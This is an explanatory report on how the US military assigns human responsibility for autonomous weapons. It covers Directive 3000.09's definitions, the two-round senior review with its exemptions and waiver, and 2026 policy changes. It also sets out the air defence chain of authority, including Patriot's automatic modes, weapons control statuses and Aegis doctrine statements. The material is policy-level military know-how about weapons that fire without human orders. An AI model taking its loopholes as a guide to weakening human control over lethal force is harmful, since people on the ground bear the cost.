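# How militaries put human responsibility for autonomous weapons into practice: approval, rules of engagement and operator training

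## What does human responsibility for a weapon that can fire by itself mean in practice?

Some weapons can find and attack a target without a person choosing it or ordering the weapon to fire. Navies and armies have used them for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles that leave a crew very little time to react. Armed forces that use these weapons say that the people who order their use and those who operate them remain responsible for the result. A machine has no duties under the law of war and no court can try it, so responsibility has to rest with someone in the chain of command.

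The United States has published its version of this principle in more detail than most countries, mainly in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy order usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care". They must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders from competent authority stating when, where and against whom troops may use force. If the weapon contains artificial intelligence (AI), a principle from February 2020 also calls for defence personnel to exercise judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". That wording covers the staff who develop the weapon as well as the troops who operate it.

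In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new text was publicly known by early December 2026, so the definitions below are those of January 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Trump did praise "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", but the memorandum's sentence that holds commanders accountable concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not targeting.

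### Why the principle needs procedures

A principle this broad cannot guide a lieutenant at a radar console who has twenty seconds to decide what to do. It also does not settle whether a mistake is the fault of the official who approved the weapon, the commander who positioned it or the operator who watched it fire.

US rules require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. Kelley Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 government paper that treats the term as flexible because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. That seems sensible, since a warship under missile attack and a drone hunting vehicles near a village need different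 things from their crews. But if the right level varies, somebody has to set it for each weapon and each mission before the shooting starts.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, and the attack breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The general principle of human responsibility doesn't settle these questions, but an order would help if it set a time limit on the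 approval or told the operators to call off the attack once the formation broke up.

A small survey suggests that broad principles alone are followed unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, asked ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project, about six tenets of "responsible AI" that the department had set out in a 2021 memo. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public radio story. Yet four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were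 at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets were issued in a memo, which has less authority than a department instruction.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is a single attack on a target, from first sighting the target to checking the result. Suppose an air defence crew faces an object flying towards the base it protects.

1. Detect. A radar picks up the object. People have little to do at this moment, but they decided earlier where the radar would look.
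2. Track. A computer joins successive radar returns into a path with a speed, a height and a heading. An operator can compare that path with known flight routes and discard a false track.
3. Identify. The computer, the operator or both label the object friendly, hostile or unknown, judging by its path and by whether it answers a coded radio query. The operator can ask other units what they see, and can correct the label.
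4. Decide. Someone with engagement authority, which is the right to order fire at a target, gives the order or withholds it. In automatic mode the system fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it, so the person's task shrinks to a veto.
5. Fire. The missile leaves the launcher and homes in on the object. Whether anyone can still call it back depends on the design of the weapon.
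6. Assess. The crew checks whether the missile hit, and whether it hit the right thing, and decides whether to fire again.

Under Pentagon policy, a machine can find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon in its last seconds without the weapon counting as autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. The policy therefore relies almost entirely on that decision. A recurring problem in the evidence on air defence is that an operator who approves a shot based on a wrong label has made the decision but still hits the wrong aircraft.

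Before the first step, people also choose where to put the weapon, which part of the sky it covers, what criteria it uses and when to switch it on. For a weapon that needs no order to fire, these may be the only choices anyone makes about a given target.

One person rarely carries out all the steps. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the usual crew for a drone strike in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Striking one target with one small drone takes three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, another operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

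### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This class includes fire-and-forget homing missiles if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will encounter only the chosen target.

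An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon that can choose and attack targets after someone switches it on is still autonomous, however closely a person watches it.

A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A crew that launches a munition to find and attack any tank of a given model has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the model.

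Journalists and scholars more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous class. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can attack on its own but an operator watches and can stop it, as with operator-supervised weapons. Sayler uses "out of the loop" for weapons that need no operator after activation.

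US policy does not require a human in the loop, according to Sayler's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). She wrote it after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The judgement that the directive calls for can consist of a person assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself. The policy also does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although Sayler's Congressional Research Service primer notes that some news reports have claimed it does.

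The same hardware can move between these classes. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, according to Just Security. If that account is right, crews use a weapon that could act autonomously as a semi-autonomous one, and it stays in that class through a combination of settings and standing procedure, either of which could be changed.

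Bondar and Mande instead criticize people for still applying the definition to the drone or missile alone. In the CSIS paper, they argue that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and directs drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. This matters for responsibility because approval and training that cover only the munition leave out the people who set up and rely on the software that picked the target.

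### Air defence systems and loitering munitions

An air defence system joins radars, computers and missiles or guns to shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones. Most of the public record concerns two American examples, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot is a ground-based missile system used by the US Army and many allies, and Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles aboard many US Navy warships. Both have an automatic mode, which is useful because a salvo can arrive faster than a crew can deal with it one target at a time. The Pentagon does not require its special senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against such attacks, provided the weapons select equipment rather than people as targets. These weapons can therefore enter service through the ordinary acquisition rules, even though they meet the Pentagon's own definition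 of autonomous.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that searches or waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Between launch and impact, the operator has a chance to look again and, with some models, to break off the attack, but the radio link may also fail or civilians may arrive. Designs differ widely in how much they leave to the operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars and attacks them by itself. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved. Bondar and Mande are more cautious. They write that Russia has come closest to complete autonomy aboard a drone, but that nobody has fielded a completely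 autonomous one.

### Four mechanisms, and how to judge them

Armed forces have four main ways of putting human responsibility into practice, and with each it is easy to mistake having a document for achieving a result. The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as eliminating them. It counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, alongside jamming and software faults. By this standard, one mistaken shot does not prove that a method is worthless, and a long stretch without accidents is only weak evidence that it works, since the weapon may hardly have fired.

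Under prior approval, senior officials examine a weapon's design, testing and legality before developers build it and again before units receive it. Good evidence that this works would be a review that stopped or changed a weapon, and test results that matched how the weapon later behaved in the field. Outsiders will struggle to find either. Congress has ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver of the directive's requirements, but the reports go to its defence committees. Pentagon officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons.

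Authority to use means that orders specify which commander may activate the weapon, in what mode and within what limits. After any launch, an investigator should be able to name the person who authorised the mode and show that they knew what the weapon would do in it. The directive also requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input.

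Rules of engagement, on which lawyers advise, specify which targets a crew may attack and under what conditions. Evidence that the rules affect behaviour would include cases where a crew held its fire or consulted a higher headquarters because the rules required it. Such cases are hard to collect because a decision not to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Failures are easier to find, and the most informative are those in which the crew knew the rule but had no time to apply it.

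Training with certification means a service formally confirms that operators can run the system and exercise judgement over its use. The directive has the services certify that operators "have been trained". Read literally, an attendance record could satisfy that wording. A stricter test would put certified crews through realistic exercises in which the system mislabels a friendly aircraft, and count how often the crews notice in time to stop the shot.

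## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is built and fielded?

In the United States, who must approve an autonomous weapon depends on what it attacks and how closely a person supervises it. Every new weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process, with its tests, safety checks and legal review. Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before developers build it, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Many weapons that can fire by themselves are exempt from this review.

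### Two rounds of signatures

The first round of approval comes before what the Pentagon calls formal development. In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to stop maturing the technology and start engineering the weapon. In smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Researchers can therefore build early prototypes before any senior official signs. The three signatories are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

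Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research chief's place as an approver, and the other two officials approve the weapon again. Fielding means any release for operational use, including a prototype that a service sends to a war zone, but not tests, exercises or experiments. All three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can block the weapon. A working group of staff from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff supports them.

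The Department of Defense lists what the officials must verify in each round:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and area | The design makes the weapon finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask for input | No separate item |
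| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Realistic tests have assessed the weapon and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
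| Operators | No separate item | Crews and commanders have and use adequate training, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The first round of review mostly covers design and plans, and the second requires results. A well-designed console is enough for the first round, but before fielding someone must have demonstrated that crews can use it to exercise judgement. Two subjects on the first list, the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets, are not listed separately on the second. The general testing rules partly fill this gap by covering the limits on time and area for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A reviewer who wanted to know how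 a munition behaved around civilian trucks in trials would have to ask under a broader heading.

Neither list includes a numerical threshold. The directive requires testing to meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could destroy a bus needs stronger proof than one that jams a drone's radio. The research chief is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself sets none, so three officials could disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable.

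The legal review is separate from the signatures and applies far more widely. The services must conduct one whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers assess whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. In practice, they ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at lawful targets at all. A favourable review covers the weapon in its intended use and does not make any particular attack lawful.

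A weapon that differs substantially from the version officials approved must be reviewed again. Under the directive, changes to the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review. A munition approved for hunting tanks in open desert would presumably need one before a unit used it against trucks in a city. The same goes for an ordinary weapon that gains an autonomous mode through a software update, unless it is exempt.

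The directive does not define "substantially", which is a problem because developers may retrain target-recognition software often. Each revision can look minor even if, after a year, the software differs greatly from the version that officials approved. Testing rules offer some protection, because they require checks that critical safety features still work when the system is changed after its initial operational tests. The Congressional Research Service reads those rules as covering changes that result from machine learning.

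### The four exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the service intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks. They may select only equipment as targets. A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than a crew could handle one by one.
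3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

The second exemption has a clear military reason because incoming missiles move so fast. The third is looser because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, even though the weapon protects a machine and nobody's life need be at stake. A supervised weapon guarding an uncrewed patrol boat could therefore skip the senior review even if its operator had several minutes to decide on each target.

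Acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record that a weapon fits an exemption, both before formal development and before fielding. The directive does not require the three senior officials to see that record. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs their approval when a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants the weapon therefore has a large say in whether senior officials examine it.

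In cases of "urgent military need", the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the two rounds of approval and their checklists. The duties to test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design it for human judgement appear elsewhere in the directive and stay in force.

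### Three weapons on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart that puts these questions in order. The first is whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon or whether the service intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If either is true, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition. If not, the next three questions cover the remaining exemptions. A weapon that fits none of them goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse, the chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

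A missile defence battery that protects an airbase, for example, has an automatic mode, so it is not purely semi-autonomous and fails the first question. It passes the second, because people work at the base, the crew can intervene, the targets are equipment and the attack leaves little time. It therefore needs no senior review. The exemption depends on how the service intends to use the battery, though. It would no longer apply if commanders wanted to use the same launchers and software to ambush enemy aircraft far from anything they were defending. The exemption also does not distinguish between a missile and an aircraft with a crew. Both might count as equipment, but shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake kills people.

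The second weapon is a small munition with a camera. Its operator picks out one vehicle on a screen, and the munition steers itself into that vehicle even if the radio link fails. The chart's first question is enough to classify it as semi-autonomous, so the later questions do not apply. A weapon can also qualify if its operator selects a group of targets. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then continue without a signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard software, and detonate on their own. An American version would probably count as semi-autonomous if each operator had chosen a discrete group, such as particular bombers parked on one apron.

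A munition can qualify as semi-autonomous even if its software can choose targets, as Anduril's Altius drones reportedly can, as long as the service does not intend anyone to use that function.

If the munition could instead fly to an area and attack any tank of a given model, it would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. It would qualify for no exemption, since it is lethal and does not defend a base, a ship or an uncrewed vehicle, so it would need both rounds of signatures or a waiver. A software update could be the only difference between this munition and the second one, so the approval process relies heavily on whoever reports such updates to the policy office.

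### What is known about the review's use

Little is public about whether the United States has approved any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In November 2023 the Associated Press reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing one for deployment. Just Security takes the Pentagon's directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive fully autonomous weapons, and it knows of no report to the contrary, but it notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying any. The directive does not ban such weapons, so the claim that the United States does not authorise their deployment can only mean that no approval is known.

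Two statements from 2026 suggest that few or no autonomous weapons have been approved. A Pentagon official said that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Another official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The second claim does not match the directive, unless switching the weapon on counts as being "in the loop".

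By law, Congress gets more information than the public does. Section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act put the duty to notify Congress of waivers into the US Code, the permanent body of federal law.

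A waiver now triggers a notice to Congress, and the approval of a lethal weapon should appear in an annual report. But the reporting provisions do not clearly cover a service's decision that its weapon is exempt, so Congress might not learn how many weapons were exempted at the first or second question of the flowchart. It is also uncertain whether the annual reports include supervised air defence systems, because the Congressional Research Service's briefing treats lethal autonomous weapons and supervised ones as separate categories.

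### Do the exemptions swallow the rule?

A critic could argue that two exemptions leave the Pentagon's senior review with little to cover. The first exempts homing munitions aimed by an operator, and the second exempts the automatic defences of bases and ships. Together they seem to cover most of the self-guiding and self-firing weapons that American forces are known to use. The review then applies mainly to a kind of weapon that the Pentagon has not acknowledged having, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review even for those weapons in an emergency.

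Defenders of the policy can reply that an exempt weapon still has to pass other checks. The testing rules apply whatever acquisition route a service chooses, and they require realistic tests against an adversary who takes countermeasures. The weapon also needs a legal review, understandable controls, trained operators and monitoring after fielding. On paper, an exempt battery must meet almost the same standards as a weapon that goes to the senior officials.

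The reply is right about the standards, but it leaves open who checks that a weapon meets them. Three officials from outside the programme must sign the finding that crews can exercise judgement over a reviewed weapon, while the service that wants an exempt weapon does most of the checking itself. The Pentagon's independent testing office approves test plans only for major programmes and others placed under its oversight, which may leave out cheap drones and small counter-drone guns. The waiver seems a smaller problem, because one named official must grant it and Congress is now told.

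The reply also assumes that the ordinary checks stay thorough, and in autumn 2026 the Pentagon began to speed some of them up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. He ordered officials to treat delay in handling requests as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, but the rules on using the weapons in operations did not change, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

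ExecutiveGov reported that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals and finish the longer-term paperwork later. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester is expected to alert Hegseth's front office.

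A gun that fires at drones approaching a base, while an operator watches and can stop it, would normally fall under the second exemption, so no senior official has to review it. The legal and safety reviews are then among the main checks left. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a jammer or a familiar gun. For a weapon that recognises targets by itself, they would need to know what it mistakes for a drone. The ten days begin only once they have the necessary information, so this check depends on lawyers being willing to call a file incomplete when their colleagues have been told that delay is a risk.

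Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new copy sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a commitment to coordinate a fielding review with help from a deputy general counsel. The deletion may only reflect a change of job titles, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain it.

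Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers military AI in general, not just weapons that select their own targets. It sends projects to more senior people for approval as their assessed ethical risk rises. In principle, a risky defensive system could therefore need approval at the highest level, whereas the American flowchart would exempt it from senior review because it is defensive. The outcome depends on an honest assessment of the risk.

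### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The American rules may soon be replaced, if they have not been already. The NSPM-11 memorandum set a 90-day deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, and it also requires a review of the text every year. No replacement was public by early December, but one could exist, because changes must be reported to the defence committees rather than to the public. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days.

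The memorandum gives mixed instructions for the new directive. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which an official could read as permission to shorten the senior review or widen the exemptions. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. The new directive must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not mention the two rounds of signatures, the exemptions or the waiver, so it does not settle whether they will remain. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April, which Bloomberg reviewed, suggests that some planners lean towards greater autonomy. It warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

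Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the update, and he told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the previous revision, was less worried about the directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

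The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill does not define appropriate judgment, a vague term it takes from the directive. None of the provisions that NOTUS described would make the three officials' signatures a legal requirement, so a later Secretary could still drop the requirement by reissuing the directive.

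A Senate panel had approved the rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill then became part of a wider budget dispute. The House and Senate were still negotiating a joint text in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled with the defence spending bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). It was not publicly known whether the autonomous weapons provisions had survived the negotiations.

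The Pentagon is creating another organisation that will have to fit into the approval process. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants to give it some of the powers of a military service, including authority over acquisition. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for senior review. That list does not include a new command that buys its own drones, so someone will have to decide who submits its weapons and who records any exemptions.

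## Who may switch an air defence system to automatic fire?

American doctrine specifies which commanders may label an aircraft hostile, order a shot at it, and loosen or tighten the general permission to fire. It is much less clear about who may switch a battery from semi-automatic to automatic fire. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review, so the choice of mode in the field may be the first time a commander decides that one of these weapons can fire without a further order.

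The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence gives the fullest public account of the chain of authority. A new edition came out in August 2025 (U.S. Army, 2025). The 2020 manual takes many of its definitions from joint doctrine, which also changed in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Units today may therefore work under somewhat different wording.

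### From the area commander to the console

The chain of authority starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theatre of war, approves the theatre's rules of engagement and appoints an area air defence commander. The area air defence commander is usually the head of the air component, but sometimes the head of the naval one. This commander writes the procedures for identifying and engaging aircraft and missiles, and controls the fire of every service's air defences. In a large theatre, regional and sector commanders take over some of these decisions.

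The Army commands its own batteries but does not fully control when they fire. Its missiles fly through airspace that other services also use, so an Army colonel can order fire only within the rules and authority that the area air defence commander has set. Army fire control officers link the two chains of command. They work around the clock beside the commander who holds engagement authority, helping to direct Army fire and protect friendly aircraft.

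A Patriot battalion runs its fight from a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant, according to the Army's *FM 44-100-2*. Each battery has its own control station. There, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and a tactical control assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile, according to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), an MIT course presentation. When a battle gets busy, both soldiers see the same display and confirm targets together, a Raytheon vice president said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

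The Army's manual calls for commanders to delegate engagement decisions to the lowest possible level. That level depends on the weapon. Crews of the Avenger, a vehicle that fires short-range Stinger missiles, commonly decide for themselves under standing rules, because a low-flying drone would be gone before a request could go up the chain and back. A Patriot crew typically waits for an order before it fires at an aircraft. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, the Air Force took all engagement authority away from Patriot units after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 and still held it when he wrote.

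Army commanders who delegate authority remain legally and ethically accountable for their subordinates' decisions, and the subordinates become responsible too. A general who lets lieutenants decide when to fire is therefore still accountable for giving them that authority.

### Labelling a target and ordering the shot

Identification authority is the right to assign an identity, such as friendly or hostile, to an unknown contact, and doctrine keeps it separate from engagement authority. The highest headquarters able to manage the fight normally keeps identification authority, and batteries report to that headquarters what their radars detect. Short-range units normally hold both authorities, since their gunners often identify aircraft by eye.

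Whoever identifies a contact uses hostile criteria that commanders set in advance. An aircraft may count as hostile if it attacks something, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to return a friendly code. A drone may count as hostile for watching friendly troops. Ballistic missiles and large rockets generally count as hostile because of what they are. A missing code is the weakest of these signs, because the transponder, the device that returns the code, may simply be broken or switched off.

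Crews prefer positive identification, which relies on sight, electronic signals or the target's physical characteristics. When they can't get it, they sort aircraft by where, when, how high and in which direction they fly. That works as long as friendly pilots keep to their assigned routes, but a damaged aircraft taking a shortcut home could look like an attacker.

Joint doctrine also separates the right to fire from commit authority, the right to order a unit to get ready, for example by tracking a target. This separation helps only if getting ready and firing are different steps at the console. According to Hawley, in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, a battalion officer's order to bring launchers to ready led directly to a launch because the batteries were already in automatic mode.

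### Hold, tight and free

The weapons control status sets how freely units may fire. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares it for a particular area and time.

- Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
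- Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that a battery may fire on unidentified aircraft only under weapons free. A commander can limit a status to one weapon, one block of airspace or one kind of aircraft, so a battery might be free to shoot at drones but need a hostile identification before firing at jets.

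No weapons control status removes the right of self-defence. Whether that right covers defending a neighbouring unit is less certain, and the U.S. Air Force leaves the question to the special instructions for each operation.

A weapons control status does not specify whether a person or a computer must identify a target. Patriot has separate settings for identification, which can be automatic or manual, and for firing, which can be automatic or semi-automatic. If both are automatic, "identified as hostile" can mean that a computer compared a track with criteria that people entered earlier. The restraint imposed by weapons tight then depends on how well the computer tells friend from enemy. With manual identification, a person has to judge the track before the battery can treat it as hostile, even if firing is automatic.

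### Centralised, decentralised and cut-off operation

The mode of control determines when a battery needs permission to fire. Under centralised control, it must get permission from a higher headquarters for each target. This lowers the risk of hitting friendly aircraft but takes time. Under decentralised control, the battery may engage on its own, while the headquarters watches and steps in only when needed, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries from firing at the same target.

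Under decentralised control, the headquarters can stop a shot but does not have to approve it, much like an operator who supervises an automatic launcher. If a decentralised battery also runs in automatic mode, neither the headquarters nor the operator has to approve a shot, and each may assume that the other is checking.

The third mode is "autonomous operations", a term that in Army usage does not refer to autonomous weapons. It begins when a unit has lost voice, data and chat links with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire and follows the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives. An order issued in quiet conditions can therefore still apply after the situation has changed, when the commander cannot ask headquarters whether an unidentified aircraft is a friendly one with a failed radio.

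Commanders can also set a different level of authority for each kind of target, so a battery might need permission from a regional commander to engage a jet but none to engage a ballistic missile.

### What Patriot does in each mode

Patriot's radar covers only a sector, so the battalion normally decides beforehand which way each battery faces. Planners or commanders also choose a method of fire. In "shoot-look-shoot", the crew or the system checks the result of one missile before firing another. In a salvo, two missiles launch almost together, so nobody can reconsider before the second launches.

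In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator vetoes the launch. According to Hawley, the operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. He mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew can automate fire against them while still approving shots at aircraft.

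A systems engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, guidance to units ruled out the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, and the Army kept relying on it afterwards. Hawley had advised caution at the time, so he is describing a dispute in which he took part. His main complaint is that the mode gives an operator few points at which to influence an engagement, short of stopping it.

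Doctrine provides three orders for stopping a shot, and they differ in what happens to missiles already in the air:

| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stops firing | Crew must prevent them from intercepting, if technically possible |
| Cease fire | Stops the firing sequence against that target, but may keep tracking it | Carry on to the target |
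| Engage hold | Blocks automatic fire at one chosen target | Carry on to the target |

"Hold fire" is the order that protects a friendly aircraft after a missile has been launched at it. If an officer under stress calls "cease fire" instead, the missile flies on. "Engage hold" exists only for Patriot and THAAD (an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude). It is mainly meant to avoid wasting a second missile on a target that another unit is already attacking. It could also save a mislabelled aircraft, but only if someone doubts that track and gives the order before the computer fires.

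### Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

On Aegis ships, the crew makes much of the firing decision in advance, using conditional rules called "doctrine statements". In each statement, the crew specifies features of a contact, such as its speed, height, range and identity, and how the ship should respond. The response can be as mild as an alert, but in the most automatic setting the ship fires without a further order at a contact that fits the statement. Operators can stop this by vetoing the engagement, switching off the statement or blocking the launchers.

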